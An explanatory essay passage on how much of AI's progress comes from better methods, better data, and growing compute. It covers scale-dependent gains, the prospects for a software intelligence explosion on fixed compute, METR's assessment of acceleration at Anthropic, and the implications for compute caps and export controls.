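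A developer who kept using little compute would have seen far less progress than the headline estimates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that methods may have improved only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, while chips following Moore's law would have become 32 times better in ten years. A 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 1.3× a year, compared with 2.1× a year for the total gain in large runs.

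### How reliable is the large-run total?

The largest Transformer in the MIT experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further. To match a modern Transformer with that budget, an LSTM would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 500 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment.

The size of the gain also depends on which network gets the 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM gets it, the modern Transformer can match the LSTM with about 365 times less compute, which is a tenth of the gain when the Transformer gets the budget.

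Small errors in the exponents have large effects when the curves are extrapolated this far. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% moves the total to 485× or 35,860×. If the curve's coefficient is held fixed instead of the loss at 10^16 FLOP, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×, which exaggerates the uncertainty. Varying the assumed loss floor between 1.6 and 2.2 mattered much less. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

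Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that scale dependence probably explains an important part of the measured gains. But Ho is wary of the extrapolation because the dependence could change at larger scales. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

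The rough agreement between 3,360× and 22,000× adds little confidence, since the range around the 2024 estimate begins at about 30×. One of the MIT paper's co-authors, replying to readers online, said that the findings would be just as interesting if the total were off by a factor of ten. The central argument requires only that the exponents differ, and the experiments support this difference much more strongly than any particular total.

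### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

When a gain grows with compute, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year and differ only in size. The series improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but by 0% compared with a dense Transformer. The second rate is zero because they assume that mixture of experts saves a constant factor of 2 over a dense Transformer.

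The 63% comes entirely from larger runs. With the published exponents, the gain over the LSTM rises by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, so compute growth of about 3.5× a year is enough to produce it. Both rates are correct, but the higher one would greatly overestimate how much next year's methods will improve on this year's, because measured progress against an old baseline can continue indefinitely even if current methods stop improving.

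Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies this to the 2024 estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that if developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the 2024 technique would have attributed all the growth in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM to better methods.

A reader objected that the technique should avoid this mistake because it uses models of many sizes from each period, and this would be right for a dataset of only Transformers. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted formula should show no progress. But the 2024 formula fitted the same exponents to LSTMs and Transformers, so it could count some of the difference between their slopes as an effect of release date. Compute also rose over time, which makes its effect hard to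 separate from that of release date. The distortion is therefore likely, but it could be at most as large as in Byrnes's example.

### Did better data do most of the work?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of counting data as part of algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. Millidge attributes almost all of that difference to larger datasets, closer to the tasks people test. Gains from data are easy to mistake for gains from scale because nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on the sort of data GPT-3 had.

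Millidge was relying mainly on experience in the field and suggested testing the question directly by training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets with the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They could not compare losses because each model had learned from different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

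For each newer recipe or dataset, they found the least compute it needed to match a score that the 2019 version had reached, then divided the 2019 version's compute by that amount.

| What changed | 2019 version | 2025 version | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Training data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 1.51× |
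| Both together | GPT-2 and OpenWebText | OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb | About 15×, from the yearly rate | 1.57× |

OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger part of the web and keeps pages that a trained classifier predicts will be useful. In this experiment, better data contributed about three times as much improvement as better model recipes.

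Patel and Han concluded that the gains from the recipe and the data are mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. The compute figures fit this conclusion less well, because changing both saved 15×, while multiplying the separate gains would give about 44×. Both results can be true, since gains that add in test scores need not multiply in compute, but multiplying the separate gains clearly overstates what a developer got from adopting both changes.

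Some individual results also depend heavily on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Its extra material probably helps little with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, because it contains much more text.

They give several reasons why their ratio may not hold for large models. Strict filtering should help large models less, because they cope better with poor text and would have to repeat a small filtered dataset many times. They also argue that many model innovations were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Their small runs, with texts of at most 2,048 tokens and the same tokenizer throughout, could not measure most of that value.

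### Reconciling the two accounts

The experiment conflicts with the MIT accounting less than it seems to. GPT-2 is already a Transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best split between model size and data for every combination, so their comparison leaves out both of the changes that dominate the MIT total. For the remaining model refinements, Patel and Han find a gain of 3.7×, while Gundlach and colleagues find between 1.33× and 2.7×, depending on how they measure it.

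The larger disagreement is about data, where the MIT accounting assumes 3× and Patel and Han find 12×. Gundlach and colleagues based their figure on an earlier comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The researchers who made that comparison reported a 10× gain for their own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, citing Patel and Han, that newer datasets could have a larger effect.

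*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done partly at Apple, provides better evidence on scale. It trained more than 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. It ranked web pages by how closely they resembled practice questions from ten standard tests, then trained models on the highest-ranked pages. These models needed 2.1× less compute to reach the same performance as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 4.7× less than models trained on the same web text without this selection. The reduction relative to the strongest alternatives stayed between 1.8× and 2.8× across the range, so gains from data do not have to disappear by 10^22 FLOP.

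But the best filter became looser as compute grew. At 10^20 FLOP, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best, while the trend suggested keeping the top 30% at 10^23. A developer who never changed the filter would lose some of the gain. The supply of text also becomes a constraint. Mohri and colleagues note that DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule.

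The Apple study also supports Millidge's point that better data often means data closer to the test. Models trained on pages chosen to resemble the ten tests did best on those tests but had narrower abilities. When the researchers instead chose pages that resembled 39 other tests, the resulting models still scored at least as well on the original ten as models trained on the usual datasets. So part of the gain is general and part comes from matching the data to particular tests.

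The two accounts use different measures of progress. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same web text and measured loss on that text. The 22,000× estimate also comes from loss, measured on a few standard collections. Training on exam-style questions can greatly raise exam scores without making a model better at predicting ordinary web pages. Better data is therefore a strong explanation for rising test scores but a weaker one for the 22,000× estimate. The MIT co-author who replied to readers made a similar distinction and said the paper does not claim that data fills the remaining gap.

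Training on the output of a larger model can also produce large gains. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Such training probably does not explain all of the estimates of fast progress, however, because some of them exclude models trained this way. Ho and colleagues excluded these models from their study of combined benchmarks and still found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

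### A check against the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes reaches a similar view of the model side by listing known improvements. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself and the right settings for it, raised compute efficiency by less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. The estimate is the product of about 3× from mixture of experts, 1.5× from the refinements in the MIT study and 2× from everything that study did not test. Byrnes also thinks the MIT figure of 1.6× for tokenizers is too high, because it appears to come from using a tokenizer built for English on text in several languages.

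To check this, Byrnes uses nanochat, an open project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, by Karpathy's estimate. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight chips, which costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of four gains:

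| Source of the saving | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that uses the chips more efficiently | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the 600× total comes from real costs. The hardware factor rests on a published trend in chip prices, but Byrnes chose the others to be plausible, and many other combinations would also give 600. The check therefore shows that slow progress in learning algorithms is compatible with the fall in cost, but it does not establish how much each factor contributed. Methods and data together still brought large savings at a fixed, modest level of performance, about 100× after removing the 6× for hardware.

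One reader argued that Byrnes relied too heavily on the MIT study, which by the reader's count tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. As evidence of larger gains, the reader cited DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, which matched two families of 2023 models on one test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data also included about 20 times as many books, so the difference could come from data. An MIT author added that many of the reader's examples, such as the Muon optimizer, appeared after the period the study covers.

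Byrnes also separates software that uses chips more efficiently from other methods, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The same reader listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of it, with no strong upward trend. Much of the work on chip efficiency only keeps larger clusters from becoming less efficient. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them reduce the share of capacity it uses from 60% to 40%, a loss that would not have occurred with a fixed set of chips. If engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company could record a 1.5× improvement in software as well as the full growth in its hardware, which would count the same gain twice.

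### What 809 released models show

Mertens and colleagues approached the question with their regression on 809 released models. For each model, they converted its MMLU-Pro score y to log-odds and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β·log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress shared across the field, the developer term measures how efficient each company is, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores and the remainder accounts for 47%. Among the best models, compute explains 80–90% of performance.

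The main example compares Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 to growth in compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to differences between the companies and −1.3 to a remainder specific to GPT-4.5. More compute could therefore account for the whole improvement. The pattern is reversed for small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to offsetting the gap in compute.

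The frontier result depends on uncertain compute figures. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while Mohri and colleagues cite about 5 × 10^26 as the best estimate for the largest pretraining runs. If GPT-4.5 had used the lower amount, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, still most of the improvement.

As a check, they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best recent model. Compute then contributed 1.5 of an increase of about 1.8. But they appear to have counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in estimating its compute at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only the parameters in use would lower its compute about 18-fold. If the slope stayed the same, compute would then contribute roughly 0.5, and methods and data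 would explain most of the improvement for this model.

Even with perfect compute figures, the main regression could not show whether methods and compute are complements. It uses the same slope β for compute in every period, so better methods can only multiply compute by a constant. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the slope change between periods. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.16 higher in the last. With a standard error of 0.19, that increase is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 34% fall in the slope to an 84% rise. The Transformer's exponent is about 39% larger than the LSTM's, so this test could miss a change of that size.

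Another result in their appendix hints that progress depends on scale. They ranked 122 models from major developers by training compute, split them into two halves, and fitted each half separately. The estimates imply that shared progress multiplied effective compute by about 1.7 among the smaller models and about 50 among the larger ones. Each half has only 61 models, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true values could be equal, so this is at most a reason to look further.

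A regression of this kind is also limited to the models developers choose to release. It can show that, among recent models, those with more compute usually score higher. But nearly all of those models are Transformers, so the Transformer cannot explain the differences between them, even if they would all work much worse without it. To measure how much the value of compute depends on the method, researchers would need to train models using older methods and as much compute as today's models use.

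## Can methods keep improving if compute stops growing?

If the stock of AI chips stopped growing, researchers would still look for better methods, but a lack of compute could hold them back in two ways. Scale-dependent methods help most in large training runs, so developers whose runs stayed the same size would no longer get the extra gains that came with growth. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. This is separate from the compute used to train the final model, and a developer could have enough for one and too little for the other.

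Both limits bear on whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, which forecasters dispute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up research again. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays about constant. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that some forecasters expect several years of progress in one year, while others think the loop would stall because new algorithms get harder to find or because the research needs more chips.

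### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). An Nvidia H100 chip runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

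| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

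The Transformer is scale-dependent, but its inventors needed only eight chips to develop it, and a single H100 could do the same arithmetic in about a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no arithmetic to test, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. But some of these nine, such as ZeRO, can only be tested on a large cluster.

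Barnett then counted how many of these innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Capping total compute at the amount OpenAI used for GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP) would have ruled out about half, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This count treats all innovations as equally important, although two of them, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The Transformer would have fitted easily under either cap. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments for the Chinchilla rule would have exceeded both, because their largest training budget for a single model was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. But Porian and colleagues later recovered nearly the same rule with 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Although they already knew what to look for, their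 result suggests that a cap would have delayed the rule's discovery, not prevented it.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, unpublished work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and later tests at larger scale. The missing later tests matter most for scale-dependent methods, whose first experiments may be too small to show that the advantage keeps growing. But researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner, so the published totals may be higher than the compute an innovation required.

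The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing by about 2.5x a year, and the speed of the hardware by 2.1x. Performance per dollar grew by only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more on hardware. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks capping compute at those levels could slow progress. But new ideas may not need that much compute. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, so the growth may partly reflect the hardware they had available.

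### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

A fixed stock of chips is much less of a problem if researchers can learn from small runs how a method will do in large ones. Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI in May 2025, thought very fast progress on fixed compute was less likely because past methods had depended on scale. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has been more optimistic about extrapolating from small experiments.

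Extrapolation can work in principle even when the new method is worse at every size tested. In the earlier example, the two methods have exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, and their curves cross at 10^16 FLOP. The new method's excess loss is about 10% higher than the old method's at 10^14 FLOP and about 5% higher at 10^15. A researcher who tests both sizes would see the gap halve and might guess that it will reverse.

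Other effects can easily hide such a trend. Poor tuning can distort comparisons between small runs, and Kaplan and colleagues derived the wrong rule for model size because of errors that matter mainly at small scale.

Extrapolation has also succeeded in some cases, such as Khatri and colleagues' predictions for long RL runs and the transfer of learning rates with μP. These methods make extrapolation more reliable for changes to a familiar recipe. Extrapolation is harder for a new kind of network, as the Transformer once was, because it might need its own settings at every size.

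### Can research labour replace experiments?

Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they would choose each one more carefully. This matters for the feedback loop, in which AI systems would supply a huge amount of research labour while the number of chips stayed the same.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Suppose labour and experiment compute start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. Total research effort rises about 30-fold with σ = 2 and tenfold with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5 it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

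Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers are close substitutes, a company should shift strongly toward compute in response, so they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

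Their baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But this treats a FLOP of experiment compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's main models. A researcher may instead need experiments close to the size of those models, and the second version counts these:

E = x · K_research / K_training

K_research is experiment compute, K_training is the compute for training runs, and x is how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive as training runs grew, even though each FLOP became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without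 more experiments.

The answers imply opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate of σ then depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices after accounting for training compute, and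 contains no separate evidence about experiments. The baseline has better data but compares two quantities that both rose steadily over the decade, so some of the relationship could be coincidence.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews this evidence and calls it mixed. It frames the disagreement as whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Barnett's data are weak evidence that they do not, since the compute behind published innovations grew by 2.5x a year, while the compute used to train notable models grew by about 4.1x. But many of those innovations came from universities or small teams, so the data are of little use for judging what the largest companies need to do.

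A fixed stock of chips would remove part of the problem. Training runs would stop growing, so a near-frontier experiment would no longer need more compute each year, and the number a company could run would hold steady. Its researchers could also learn more from each experiment if AI systems proved better than people at extrapolating, which would raise x.

### What DeepSeek-V3 can tell us

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of progress on restricted hardware. US export rules kept Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Its engineers had the chips calculate while data was still moving between them, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The model was competitive with the best open models of the time.

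The case shows that a shortage can direct research toward methods that get around it. But the H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so DeepSeek had to work around slow connections between chips more than a lack of FLOP. The final run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. DeepSeek's published training time also leaves out its earlier research and experiments, which matter most for finding methods.

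DeepSeek also benefited from work by others with more compute. The company had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and that share may be too high because developers tend to cite themselves. The model's training text also included some answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that a company with fewer and slower chips can follow closely behind the leaders, but weak evidence about how fast the field would advance if everybody's compute stopped growing.

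### Returns to research, and why scale dependence inflates them

Even with enough experiment compute, the feedback loop would need research to pay off quickly enough. Forecasters describe this with a parameter r, the returns to research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

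r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. Once AI systems do the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, so each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, each round takes longer and the acceleration dies out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but cautions that the data are limited.

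Scale-dependent methods inflate r because part of the measured growth in efficiency comes from larger training runs. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which give an efficiency gain of 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. If a developer adopts the method when its runs use 10^22 FLOP and measures the gain after they have grown to 10^25, it will record 4x. If its compute had stayed at 10^22, the gain would have stayed at about 1.8x, assuming a smooth curve between the two points.

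How much this matters depends on how far compute grows between comparisons. In a second made-up example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It can judge its new methods at either scale:

| | At 2026 scale | At 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods need to match it | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
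| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The second column is the one to use if compute is fixed. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress in much the same way as the first column but every few months, so compute grows little between comparisons. He concludes that scale dependence probably wouldn't slow an explosion significantly.

Davidson's example assumes a large one-year improvement in how methods scale with compute. For the gain to rise from 2.5 to 3.3 when compute triples, the 2026 methods need a scaling exponent about 26% larger than that of the 2025 methods. That is about two-thirds of the improvement from the LSTM to the Transformer, whose exponent is about 39% larger. Ordinary years have probably brought smaller improvements. Comparing methods every three months instead of once a year would also cut the error to about a quarter of its size.

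But a small correction can still decide the outcome. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, and going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the logarithm by 24%. The same correction would turn an r of 1.9 into 1.4 and an r of 1.2 into 0.9, which is below the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also finds a close result, with an explosion in 49% of its simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the true chance could be lower.

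Davidson's argument also applies mainly to internal figures that companies have not published. The bias in public estimates of efficiency could be much larger, because they often compare models made many years apart, during which compute grew by factors of thousands or more. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would largely settle this.

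Anson Ho leans the other way in the 2026 survey for Epoch AI, arguing that there is reason to doubt an explosion if a handful of scale-dependent changes produced much of the measured gain. Tillman, writing for Forethought, thinks this possibility could count for or against an explosion. Progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than the headline estimates suggest, which suggests it will be slower in future too. But if each level of compute makes new methods available, the past is a poor guide to what researchers will find at levels nobody has reached. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP might draw on many methods that are useless at 10^27.

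Tillman's second argument is a reason to be less certain, but it gives little support to the idea of an explosion at today's scale, because the new methods become available as a result of compute growth. If compute were fixed at today's level, researchers would be limited to methods that work at that level, and these could run out.

Some forecasting models rule out an explosion by assumption. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat progress in methods as a by-product of investment in compute. They derive that growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which has been exponential since 2019, must be proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in compute therefore also slows methods in their model, but this result follows from the assumption and doesn't test it.

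Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that applies even when r is high. Growth can head toward infinity in a finite time only if the length of each trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Training a new model on a fixed set of chips currently takes weeks or months. Progress could still be faster than exponential even if the trips don't shorten this way.

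### What happened inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

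That figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. The main estimate, 1.9x, comes from an index of benchmark scores. Other choices of analysis give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If this is right, research can speed up without training runs growing faster to match. But those runs were still getting larger, so the part of progress that depends on scale continued as before.

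Training compute is only one of the two kinds that matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more experiment compute as well. Tadepalli, who also wrote the simulation study above, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

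Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company doubles its experiment compute to keep up. Progress then doubles, with 55% of the increase (on a log scale) due to AI and 45% due to compute. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

By the same formula, without more chips, doubling researchers' output would make progress only 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would require AI to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. By this account, AI could achieve less on fixed compute than Anthropic's recent pace suggests, although its effect would still be large.

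Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from the company's incentives rather than observing it. If the company could not get chips quickly, it would have added less experiment compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes the cost of serving customers. Experiment compute was presumably also growing before October 2025, so only growth faster than the earlier trend would help explain an acceleration.

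Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made researchers more productive, one could reasonably count their benefit as an effect of AI. This choice matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the speed-up must plausibly come from AI and not from more compute or other inputs. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for the question of fixed compute, because the extra experiments would not be available if compute stopped growing.

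Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this information to work out r or to check for a shortage of experiment compute. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should ask to see the full report.

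Anthropic has since proposed a partial remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists the allocation of compute as one of three things to measure publicly. Regular figures that separated the compute used for experiments from that used for final training runs would let researchers test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

### Caps, export controls and smaller developers

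One objection to capping the size of training runs is that better methods will make any cap obsolete. Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so it would also restrict research. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much compute with the original methods.

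If much of that progress depended on growing runs, the cap would stay effective longer. In Patel and Han's experiment, which kept compute at 10^19 FLOP, model recipes and data together improved by 1.57x a year. At that rate, a capped run would be worth only about ten times as much after five years. The rate could be different at 10^24 FLOP, and developers could partly get around the cap by training on the output of existing larger models. Still, Forethought reasonably concludes that scale dependence makes a hard cap more effective and weakens the case for banning research.

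The opposite policy, slowing progress in methods while compute grows, looks harder. Tillman cites a proposal of this kind called AI 2040, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. As runs grew, methods that depend on scale would become more valuable and easier to notice, so researchers would probably find them anyway.

A limit on single training runs also lets a company run as many small experiments as it likes. Tadepalli argues that the importance of experiment compute is a reason to restrict it directly. Barnett's results suggest that a limit on experiment compute would have to be very tight to stop people from finding new methods, at least until the end of the decade, when typical experiments may be much larger. Such a limit might do more to slow the biggest companies, which run many large experiments at once.

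The same distinction applies to export controls on chips. Barnett thinks they are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in rival countries, because the chips already there are sufficient for the experiments. But a country that can find or copy a method may still lack the compute to get its full benefit. Suppose one developer has a tenth of another's compute. If both use a method with a scaling exponent of 0.08, the developer with less compute has 20% higher excess loss. If both switch to a method with an exponent of 0.10, both improve, but the gap widens to 26%.

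Differences of this size are common. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute also makes experiments harder to run. Publication helps smaller developers because they can adopt a method without running all the experiments behind it, including the failed ones. Training on a larger model's output also helps them. Strict filtering of training text is more useful when compute is scarce, and so are the newer optimizers, if Wen and colleagues are right. The best methods for a small developer may therefore differ from those for a large one, and copying the leaders' published choices could be a mistake.

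## Are better methods and cheap compute rival explanations of AI's progress?

The Transformer's gains depend on both researchers' ideas and growing compute, although popular accounts of AI's progress often credit only one of the two. According to curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer needs 7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, and 340 times less to match one trained with 10^22. Growth in compute therefore accounts for much of the Transformer's value in large runs, where much of what the compute achieves also depends on using a Transformer. Several well-known essays seem to favor one explanation, but none of them treats the other as irrelevant.

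### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He thought researchers miss this because they plan as if their compute were fixed, which would make adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

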